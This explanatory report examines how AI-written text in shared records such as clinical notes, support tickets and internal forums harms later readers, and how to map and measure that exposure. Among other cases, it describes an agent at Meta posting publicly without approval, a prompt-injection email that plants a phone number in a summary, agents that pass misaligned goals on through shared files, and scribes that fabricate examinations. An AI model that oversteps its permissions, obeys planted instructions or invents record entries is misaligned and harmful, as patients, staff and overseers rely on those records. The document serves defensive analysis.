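# AI-written text in shared records: how it harms people who never used the assistant, and how to limit it

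## How a model's answer reaches people who never asked for it

A shared record is a document, such as a ticket, clinical note, case file or forum thread, that people other than its author rely on. Staff at hospitals, councils and companies have long written these records by hand or from templates. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a growing share of them. They turn phone calls into support tickets, draft the notes of medical appointments and answer questions on internal forums.

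Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studied AI transcription tools in social work, argues that these tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, also warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly. Those consequences can affect the patient or client whom the text describes, and the colleague who opens the file months later and acts on it, even if neither of them ever used the tool.

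### From an answer to an entry

Someone who asks a chat assistant a question knows how they worded it, what material they gave the model and which parts of the reply looked doubtful, none of which the answer includes. They can ask again or ignore the reply, and if they notice a mistake, it usually doesn't spread.

A model's reply can reach people who never asked for it once someone files it, for example by signing, saving or posting it, so that it becomes an entry in a shared record. Later readers are the people or programs that use an entry without having taken part in the exchange that produced it. They get the conclusion without the question, often without the source, and without the asker's doubts unless the asker wrote them down. The entry also appears under the name of a colleague or the organisation, and readers tend to trust it as they would trust that colleague.

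An AI scribe, for example, is a tool that listens to a consultation or meeting and drafts the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial scribes. Some were telephone consultations, where a physical examination is impossible, but two of the three products still wrote examinations into the notes. On one call the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note included a physical-examination section describing the rash. The clinician on that call is well placed to spot the error, but a doctor who opens the note the following year is very unlikely to, because findings under that heading normally mean that someone examined the patient.

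The later doctor may have nothing to check the note against. NHS England, in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the user of the scribe accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and tells them to check the output every time. Once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion limits how much sensitive audio the organisation holds, but it also removes the only full account of what the patient said.

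The write path is the route by which a model's output becomes an entry, including any human approval on the way. For an AI scribe, a recording normally becomes a transcript and then a draft, which a clinician reads, edits and signs. The possible outputs listed in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* include referral letters, patient letters, clinical codes, fields in the health record and suggested tasks. Under the guidance, organisations should ensure that users review and approve every output before anything further happens. How much that approval means in practice depends on who gives it. A passage from the Ada Lovelace report, included in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, describes social workers who assume full responsibility for the tools but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" means.

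Text can also enter a shared record without a person approving it first. An AI agent is a model that can act through software as well as produce text, and an organisation may let it post, save or update records directly.

### What an entry can carry

An entry can cause harm if it contains a false or incomplete statement, information that was valid only for another case, or an instruction that an outsider planted. A check that catches one of these problems may not catch another.

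False and incomplete statements are the most familiar problem. A fabrication, or hallucination, is a statement in an entry that nothing in the source supports. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the entry leaves out. Fox and colleagues found many of both. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note stated an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note could withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The scribe recorded the advice but not the diagnosis, so the plan had no stated reason. Other errors alter a fact. In one note, a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception became one that the clinic had performed that day. The researchers class these errors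 separately, as wrong output, though they are also fabrications as defined above.

The invented details tend to look ordinary. When a name was inaudible or nobody had mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes in these cases filled in something specific without leaving a gap or warning. One patient was named "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, which a reader has a better chance of noticing. Fox and colleagues expect such details to be easy to miss, but they did not test what clinicians catch when signing the notes. About a third of the notes contained at least one failure by their strict standard, though that figure depends heavily on the standard used.

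In social care, the person a record describes may have little idea that it contains an error. The charity CARE (2026), summarising the Ada Lovelace research, says 85 local authorities use transcription tools for social care and mentions false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. A social worker who inherits such a file has to take the warning seriously.

An error is harder to recognise when the information was correct for the case it was written for. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions for several users and keeps a shared store of past exchanges. One user asks how many patients there were last year, and the agent correctly answers zero. Another asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. For this user, the correct answer is two, and the agent stores the explanation. A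 third user then asks the original question without explanation and gets two. This user meant the calendar year, so the answer is wrong, and they have no way of knowing that the agent used someone else's definition.

Nobody in this example made a mistake or meant any harm, but the condition attached to the information was lost. Reusing information outside the case, user or period for which it was valid is a scope error. Comparing the entry with its source will not reveal the error, because the two agree.

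An agent can also write valid information to the wrong person's record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines agents that look up a customer and then change that customer's record. When the lookup hid a second matching customer, or included it only in a count of matches, many agents wrote to whichever record they could see. In a retail test designed to include such a mix-up, agents changed the wrong customer's account and disclosed information from it whenever that customer came first in the lookup's results. The instruction was legitimate, and the content may well have been accurate for the intended customer.

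In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Suppose a customer's email contains a line telling any assistant that summarises it to include a particular phone number for refunds. An employee asks for a summary, the model adds the number, and the employee files the result in the ticket. The next colleague to open the ticket finds the attacker's number in what looks like an internal note. The attacker can do this by sending an email, without an account on the ticket system.

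Security researchers have begun to treat this onward movement as a distinct problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists shared artifacts, shared memory and messages between agents as places where agents can write poisoned content. In August 2026, practitioners who contribute to the list of risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. Relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking therefore reflects expert judgement of the danger more than recorded damage.

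### Who, or what, reads it

The obvious later reader of an entry is a person, who uses it to make a decision, such as what dose to give, whether to refer a patient, or what to change on a server. False content causes harm through a person only if that person believes it and acts on it, so experience and suspicion offer some protection.

Staff open most shared records in a web browser or something built like one, which turns some of an entry's characters into formatting, links, images or running code before anyone sees it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes the weakness that makes this dangerous, which is that software passes a model's output to other components without enough validation or cleaning. In one of its examples, a model generates JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, or Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the browser interprets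 it. The result can be cross-site scripting, in which someone else's code runs inside a page the reader trusts. OWASP distinguishes this weakness from overreliance, its term for people depending too heavily on a model's output. Doubting the entry doesn't protect a reader from the attack, because opening the page is enough to trigger it. Only the people who build the record system can prevent it.

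An entry can also influence people who never open it, because many workplace assistants search an organisation's documents before answering. Amazon described a case of this kind in early 2026, when it responded to press reports blaming AI for outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice which the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon says the failure was as large as it was because its own systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, and denies that AI-written code played any part.

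Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times account that is less favorable to Amazon. The Financial Times had seen two drafts of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone removed the reference before the meeting. The Amazon and Financial Times accounts disagree about how often AI tools contributed, but neither casts doubt on the wiki episode, in which a model presented outdated text as current advice. Amazon does not say who wrote the wiki page, but the mechanism would be the same whether the author was a person or a model.

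A model that reads a record may then write to it, and the next model continues from that text, so the text can have an effect even if no person reads it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments in which Das and colleagues (2026) gave agents misaligned goals. With their dedicated memory switched off, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

### The Meta forum incident of March 2026

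A wrong answer on an internal forum at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how few steps can separate a model's output from harm. The Information broke the story using internal communications and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's response.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on a forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, compared the agent to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a user's behalf. After analysing the question, the agent posted its reply publicly in the thread without the engineer's approval. The Verge describes the reply as meant only for the engineer, but says it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to post it.

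An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the event SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, and has since fixed the problem. Published accounts differ slightly. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the event to 18 March, although both original reports place it in the week before they appeared.

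Meta played the incident down. Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and the company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Clayton told The Verge that the agent took no technical action beyond posting, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. A disclaimer in the footer identified the bot, and Clayton said the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew it was one. In this view, the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

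This is partly fair. Readers in this case did not mistake a machine's text for a colleague's, and the case is evidence against relying on a label alone to make people careful. Whoever carries out a technical change can also often test it first. But the exception in "beyond posting" is the important step. If the agent had shown its analysis only to the engineer, who had asked for it and knew where it came from, the engineer would have read it before anyone could act on it, and might have caught the mistake or kept the answer private.

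Limiting what the agent could do to Meta's systems would not have helped, because an employee with the necessary permissions did the damage. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

The Verge suggests that a human adviser might have tested further and made a fuller judgement before sharing the advice. This is plausible, but the article gives no details of the advice, so an outsider cannot tell whether a competent colleague would have made the same mistake, or how easily the employee who followed the advice could have found the error.

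## Mapping where models write, who reads and how far an entry spreads

The trouble at Meta began when one engineer asked an agent for an answer and the agent posted it to a whole forum. To find such steps before something goes wrong, an organisation needs a list of the ways its models can write to shared records, showing where an unchecked answer from each could end up.

### Listing the write paths

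A list of the AI tools an organisation has bought is a poor place to start, because models often come with software it already has. ServiceNow's *Generate the resolution notes* (2026), a manual page for IT support ticket software, explains that certain AI features are switched on automatically for new customers. CARE reports that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one healthcare platform, Accurx. Staff also bring their own tools. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, quotes the UK health minister, Wes Streeting, who had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using AI to record notes before their employers had caught up.

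Mapping works better when it starts from the records. For each system, this means listing the fields that hold text or codes and everything that can write to them, such as a button that produces a draft, an agent with its own account or a person pasting from a chatbot. Administrators can find the buttons and accounts in the system's settings. They will usually learn about the pasting only by asking staff, who are unlikely to answer honestly if it gets them into trouble.

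Each write path then gets a row listing what the model reads, which field it writes, whether a person approves the text, who can open the result, and which programs reuse it.

What the model reads matters because its input can already contain mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 scripted errors, ten when interpreting the patient and ten when interpreting the clinician. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, eight from the patient's speech and three from the clinician's. The other repeated 12, ten from the patient's speech and two from the clinician's. A likely reason for the difference between speakers is that the clinician's own words were on the recording in the language of the note. Review may not help much, since a clinician who relied on the interpreter heard the same mistakes.

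The map should record what the user can review and approve, not only whether approval is required. NHS England suggests asking a supplier whether the user can review the clinical codes an AI scribe assigns, and whether the user controls what goes into other systems. A clinician may read the note carefully and never see the code attached to it, even though most software will act on the code rather than the note.

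### One support ticket and one clinical note

Suppose an employee cannot connect to the company network from home, and a support agent fixes the problem by turning off a security check on that employee's laptop only. When the agent selects "Resolve", ServiceNow's software can draft resolution notes from the ticket's descriptions, work notes and comments if they contain at least 50 relevant words. The manual describes reviewing the draft as optional but "a good idea". The agent then selects "Resolve" again to file the notes, whose stated purpose is to inform other agents who meet similar problems.

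AI can also turn the same ticket into a knowledge article. Microsoft documents a preview feature that does this for resolved cases in Dynamics 365, its customer-service software. The feature compares each case with the existing articles and writes a new article if it finds a gap. Administrators can let it publish every article marked compliant, and they can have new articles start with that status, in which case nobody has to read them before publication. Microsoft describes a safer arrangement, in which articles start as pending and a reviewer clears them. The feature can also process up to 100,000 old cases in one run, which an administrator cannot stop once it has started. Microsoft recommends smaller batches.

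For the clinical note, suppose a patient mentions breathlessness during an appointment and the AI scribe leaves it out. The table shows the write paths for both examples, assuming the company in the ticket example uses features like ServiceNow's and Microsoft's.

| | Resolution notes | Knowledge article | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Ticket descriptions, work notes, comments | Case details and notes, customer emails, conversation summaries | Recorded speech, sometimes earlier health records |
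| What it writes | The resolution notes field | A new article | The note; in some products also codes, letters and suggested tasks |
| Who approves | The support agent, who can skip the review | A reviewer, or nobody if publishing is automatic | The clinician, who should review every output |
| Who can open it | Support staff | Support staff, and customers if the company publishes externally | Other clinicians, and anyone who receives a letter drawn from it |
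| Which programs reuse it | Tools that write knowledge articles | Microsoft's Copilot assistant | Billing software, disease registries, AI summarisers |

The ticket has two columns because each program that turns an entry into new text creates its own write path. By the end of the second column, advice that suited one laptop may be on a customer website as a general fix. Articles also draw on customers' emails, so an instruction planted in an email could spread the same way.

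### What happens after filing

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a clinical note spreads after it is signed. Another clinician may read it, a later note may repeat parts of it, and a referral letter may summarise it. Orders, billing codes, quality measures, registries and other AI tools may also draw on it. If the scribe left out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can carry over into the next medication list, and if the note omits the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why.

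Sorin and Klang accept that clinicians must review notes, but argue that review cannot catch everything because a note doesn't show what was left out. They want researchers to track errors from the visit through the draft, the signed note and anything later, and to check whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. Their article is a short argument without its own data, but it identifies a real gap, since most evaluations of scribes stop at the draft.

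Nolan reports a case that shows the whole route from an AI-written entry to its effect on a patient. A London man in his twenties, who did not have diabetes, was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His GP practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes. Around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, an entry marked as generated by Annie appeared in his record. It described chest pain and likely angina, listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

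A staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. An NHS representative called this a "one-off case of human error", but it can also be true, as another NHS worker told Nolan, that such errors are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis, though Nolan could not establish the exact link. The error came to light because a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis and the patient could say it was wrong.

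### Copy-forward before AI, and since

Copy-forward, carrying text from an earlier entry into a later one, was common in hospitals long before AI scribes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from one US health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all the text was duplicate. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and nearly half of the duplicate text came from a different author. They warn of "viral copies of errata" that become impossible to correct because there are so many. But they consider copying a rational habit, because the software requires a new note for each encounter and copying is the main way to keep old information in view.

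Estimates of how much copied text is wrong depend on how strictly it is checked. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, asked physicians to compare notes from successive days at two Seattle hospitals. About one pair in five showed some risk, mostly slight. One note still listed a scan as planned, though the results appeared elsewhere in the same note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes from 2022 against orders, test results and medication records. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving.

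Grattan and colleagues did not check the text that doctors had newly typed, so their count cannot show that copying makes notes worse overall. Only outdated statements, the kind of error one would expect from copying, became more common as the copied share of a note rose.

AI scribes might reduce copying, since they draft from the conversation instead of yesterday's note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) found copied content in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of other notes in 14 US emergency departments. Clinicians chose when to use the tool, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also didn't measure how often clinicians copied text from AI-assisted notes into later ones, which determines how far a scribe's error spreads.

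*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the possibility that AI errors are more uniform than clinicians' errors and stand out less, and so are more likely to spread unnoticed. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

### When another model reads the entry

An AI summary can carry an error forward without repeating any phrases, so a search for duplicate text will miss it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, using records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models. One model rewrote a passage in each record, then added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, worded as a possibility. Other models summarised the hospital stay twice, once from the record with the addition and once without it. Any diagnosis that appeared only in the first summary had come from the planted text.

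Between 2.5% and 31.2% of the planted diagnoses reached the summary, depending on the model and the type of diagnosis. The models almost always still described them as possibilities, and standard measures of summary quality barely changed. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that only 14 of the additions were truly unsupported, which somewhat weakens these rates. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The review deliberately included many cases in which the diagnosis had spread, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often diagnoses spread.

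The two models whose summaries scored highest for accuracy also repeated the most planted diagnoses. This makes sense, because the models were instructed to keep every hedge as they found it, and an accurate summary of a wrong record repeats its errors. If the pattern holds, buying a more accurate summariser will not solve the problem and may make it slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. This made later summaries slightly but consistently worse than inserting copied human text of the same length did. Having a model reword the human text made almost no difference, so the decline came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

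When an assistant searches a knowledge base, one article can shape hundreds of answers without being copied, as with the outdated wiki page at Amazon. Entries spread furthest when developers use them to train new models. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that models trained on records with repeated omissions may learn to treat the absence of disease as normal.

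No published study appears to have followed AI-written errors through a working record system to the later entries and decisions they affected. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they planted the errors in old records and followed them for one step.

### Estimating exposure

Even without such a study, an organisation can make a rough estimate for each write path. Let N be the number of entries and e the share that contain an error. Let c be the share of those errors that someone catches before filing. A carrier is a filed entry that contains the error, and m is the average number of later entries that copy it from each carrier. Finally, r is the number of readers per entry, and a is the share of readings that lead someone to act on the error. Then:

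Expected actions = N × e × (1 − c) × r × a ÷ (1 − m)

The division by 1 − m accounts for copies of copies. Each original carrier produces m copies on average, those produce m² more, and so on. The sum 1 + m + m² + … equals 1 ÷ (1 − m) when m is below 1. If m is 1 or above, the number of carriers keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, such as the patient's discharge or a correction.

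The following figures are illustrative. Of 1,000 entries with an error rate of 0.25, 250 are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of them, 100 go into the record uncorrected. With m at 0.5, these become 200 carriers. If each carrier has three readers, there are 600 readings, and if 5% of readings lead to action, people act on a false entry 30 times. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | In the example | Changed to | Expected actions |
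|---|---|---|---|
| e, error rate | 0.25 | 0.125 | 15 |
| c, share caught | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15 |
| m, copies per carrier | 0.5 | 0.75 | 60 |
| r, readers per entry | 3 | 16 | 160 |
| a, share who act | 0.05 | 0.2 | 120 |

From this starting point, catching slightly more errors before filing prevents the most actions. Raising c by a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.66, prevents 15% of the actions, while lowering e, r or a by a tenth prevents 10% and lowering m by a tenth prevents about 9%. Reducing copying matters more where people copy heavily. At an m of 0.9, the same 100 uncorrected entries become 1,000 carriers and lead to 150 actions.

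The inventory helps because every kind of reuse adds to m. Suppose an organisation introduces an AI tool that summarises each entry once and keeps a quarter of the errors. That raises m from 0.5 to 0.75 and doubles the expected number of actions, although the original entries are no worse.

N comes from system logs. Researchers have studied both e and c, and their results vary by setting and standard. The evidence for m is indirect. In Steinkamp and colleagues' records, total text was about twice the new text, which is what an m of 0.5 would produce. But that is an average, and an error in a medication list probably gets copied far more often than one in a note of a phone call.

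Some clinical notes are read much more than others. Payne and colleagues found 16.1 views per hospital progress note, excluding views by physicians on the patient's own team, though one person may account for several views. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* reports that eye doctors opened a median of zero earlier eye-clinic notes per visit.

Of the inputs, *a* has the least evidence behind it. Measuring it means watching what readers do with an entry known to be wrong, and no one seems to have done this for AI-written entries in a live system. It also differs greatly between readers. A person may doubt a strange diagnosis, but software that invites every patient with a diabetes code to a screening will act on a wrong code every time, so software needs its own calculation.

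Multiplying averages can also mislead. If the errors that slip past a reviewer are also the ones that later readers find most believable, the formula gives too low a figure. Separate estimates for obvious and plausible errors reduce the problem. An organisation can replace some guesses with its own data. It can count views in its access logs, as Payne and colleagues did, and search later entries for distinctive phrases from errors it has already found. To estimate a, it would have to ask the people who opened those entries what they did next.

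## Measuring how often AI-written entries are wrong

The error rate, e, is one input to an estimate of exposure. Researchers have studied it most closely for AI scribes, because they can check the note against a recording of the consultation. Their results vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

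To audit a consultation note, an auditor checks each statement in it against the recording to find fabrications and altered facts. The auditor also checks the recording for points missing from the note, which is harder because much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note. The auditor then decides which differences count as errors, and that decision can change the measured error rate more than the choice of AI product does.

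### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues were unusually open about the method of their August 2026 census, publishing every prompt, model version and verdict, though not the notes themselves. Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the three scribes worked from replayed audio. The third worked from a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, in different templates, which brought the total to 565 notes.

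Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 passes, it looked for one known type of failure, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full note and transcript, and were instructed to refute every one they defensibly could. If they disagreed, another OpenAI model decided. This left 618 errors, about one in ten of those pursued.

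The surviving findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified failure. Different passes often caught the same error, and by one estimate the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

None of the scribes had a patient record to draw on. In a hospital, the record would often supply the patient's name and sex, and the software would have the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. This figure isn't a forecast for a hospital's own notes, because it assumes that a record would prevent every error of these two kinds and cause no new ones.

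Ten telephone consultations whose notes recorded a physical examination account for 42 of the findings, or roughly 13 distinct errors. The grading models rated all 42 critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Fox and colleagues don't give a rate for this failure because they had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

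Another failure did not fit any of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately decided on a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. Checking only whether the clinician mentioned a thumb splint would not catch this error, because the recording includes those words.

The overall rate depends on the mix of consultations, because the rate was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US visits and about 17% for the scenarios the researchers wrote. Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because the product with the lowest rate was the only one given a transcript, so it could not make transcription errors.

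Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more checking. They used none of its commercial products in the study. Fox, a physician, reviewed a random sample of verified findings mixed with rejected ones, without knowing which were which, and judged 20 of the 21 verified findings genuine. An independent clinician accepted all 12 verified findings in a different sample. The two clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected findings, so their agreement does less to confirm the verified ones. Either the models applied a stricter standard than a doctor would, or doctors tend to agree with error reports they are shown.

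### How the standard changes the rate

To measure the effect of strictness, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, this time under a lenient instruction. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject any proposed error that was a normal documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, and any it was uncertain about. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

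| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Either 28% or 97% of the same notes contain a failure, depending on the standard, and neither figure is the true rate. The strict standard's 28% is closer to the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, while the lenient standard's 97% is closer to the share that a careful colleague would send back for some correction. Even under the strict instruction, replacing one model with another doubled the share of notes with a failure.

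The choice of standard affects the count much more for some types of error than for others. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. The strict panel also rejected many complaints about omissions. In a sample of 40 of these rejections, ten were because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is defensible if the later reader reads the whole note, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy field will miss an allergy that the scribe put in the history.

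This may help explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of verified findings in the census, while they made up 54% to 86% of all errors in four earlier sets of results. Vendors' research shows similar effects. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Vachhani and colleagues in which counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the rate of flagged hallucinations from 35.2% to 9.1%.

The standard for what counts as an error also affects estimates of exposure. The share of readings that lead someone to act on an error, a, will be much lower for a misplaced heading than for a wrong dose. Someone who takes the error rate, e, from an audit that counts minor errors and a from experience with serious ones will predict far too much harm.

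### What clinicians found in their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-drafted notes from real appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. They scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Omissions were the most common problem, found in 18% of the rated drafts, followed by hallucinations in 11.5%.

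Taylor and colleagues describe 94.7% of the notes as free from significant errors because only 5.3% had an error rated 4 or 5. A false statement that a patient had diabetes was rated 4, but a false statement that a patient was on methadone was rated 3, so a note with the methadone error could still count among the 94.7%. Only 68% of the notes got a perfect score, so the same ratings could be reported as a problem in about one note in three or a serious problem in one in 19.

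The physicians had been in the room, so they could recognise errors that a recording would not reveal. But they rated the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, so they would not notice if a note left out a detail they had forgotten. The physicians had also volunteered to try the tool early, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

There is some evidence that unaided clinicians miss many errors in AI-written notes. In a vendor's 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the difference could be the automated reviewer's false alarms.

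### Comparisons with notes written by people

The studies by Fox and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues did not compare the scribes with people, so their figures cannot show whether AI makes records worse. Reddy and colleagues, at the US Veterans Health Administration, compared the two by giving recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

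Some of the recordings were difficult on purpose. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, NEJM Clinician reports. The gap between people and the AI tools was largest for the noisy visit, about back pain, where people averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the tools 20.3, according to the medical reference service epocrates. A clinic with noisy rooms should therefore test an AI scribe in those rooms.

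These scores can't be converted into error rates, because raters also gave points for organisation and usefulness. The scale has also had reliability problems. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores for the same note were almost unrelated. Inconsistent rating is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, probably with fewer interruptions than in a normal clinic.

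*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, compares AI and physician notes for the same appointments. Several of the researchers work for Suki AI, which makes the scribe they tested. Fox and colleagues report that the study found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' figure may be high partly because physicians write down things they saw or already knew, which a reviewer working from a recording would mark as unsupported.

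### From sentences to notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted sentences rather than notes, and found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 (1.47%). They had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write 450 notes from transcripts of simulated UK consultations. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The preprint lists the researchers' affiliation as Tortus AI, a scribe company, and they started from the company's own prompts.

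A rate of 1.47% sounds far better than one note in three, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and the sentences are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 36% of such notes would therefore contain a hallucination. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which gives 35%. The true share could be lower because errors tend to cluster, and a note with several hallucinations counts only once. It cannot be higher than 42%, which would be the share if the 191 hallucinated sentences were all in different notes.

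The errors in this study clustered in some set-ups. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups, mostly different prompts, on 25 consultations each. One that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 54 hallucinations, while one of the best produced three. The 1.47% is an average over all 18 set-ups, so it doesn't describe any single product.

If the roughly 265 distinct errors in the census had fallen at random among its 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one. The actual share was 31.3%, so assuming that errors are independent overstated it, but not by much.

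The two studies do not confirm each other, because the 36% figure excludes omissions, unlike the 31.3% figure, and the reviewers worked to different standards.

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They emphasise that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. An audit that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

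### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, also tested AI scribes by giving the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted a place on its list of approved vendors. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that these evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes from all 20 vendors that won approval.

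Nine of the 20 systems fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures count vendors, so they look worse than a rate per note would. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 12 and 24 of them (30% to 60%) had the wrong drug. Mental health details were missing from 23 notes (58%). With only two recordings, one unclear drug name could account for many of the errors, and the Auditor General doesn't name the drugs.

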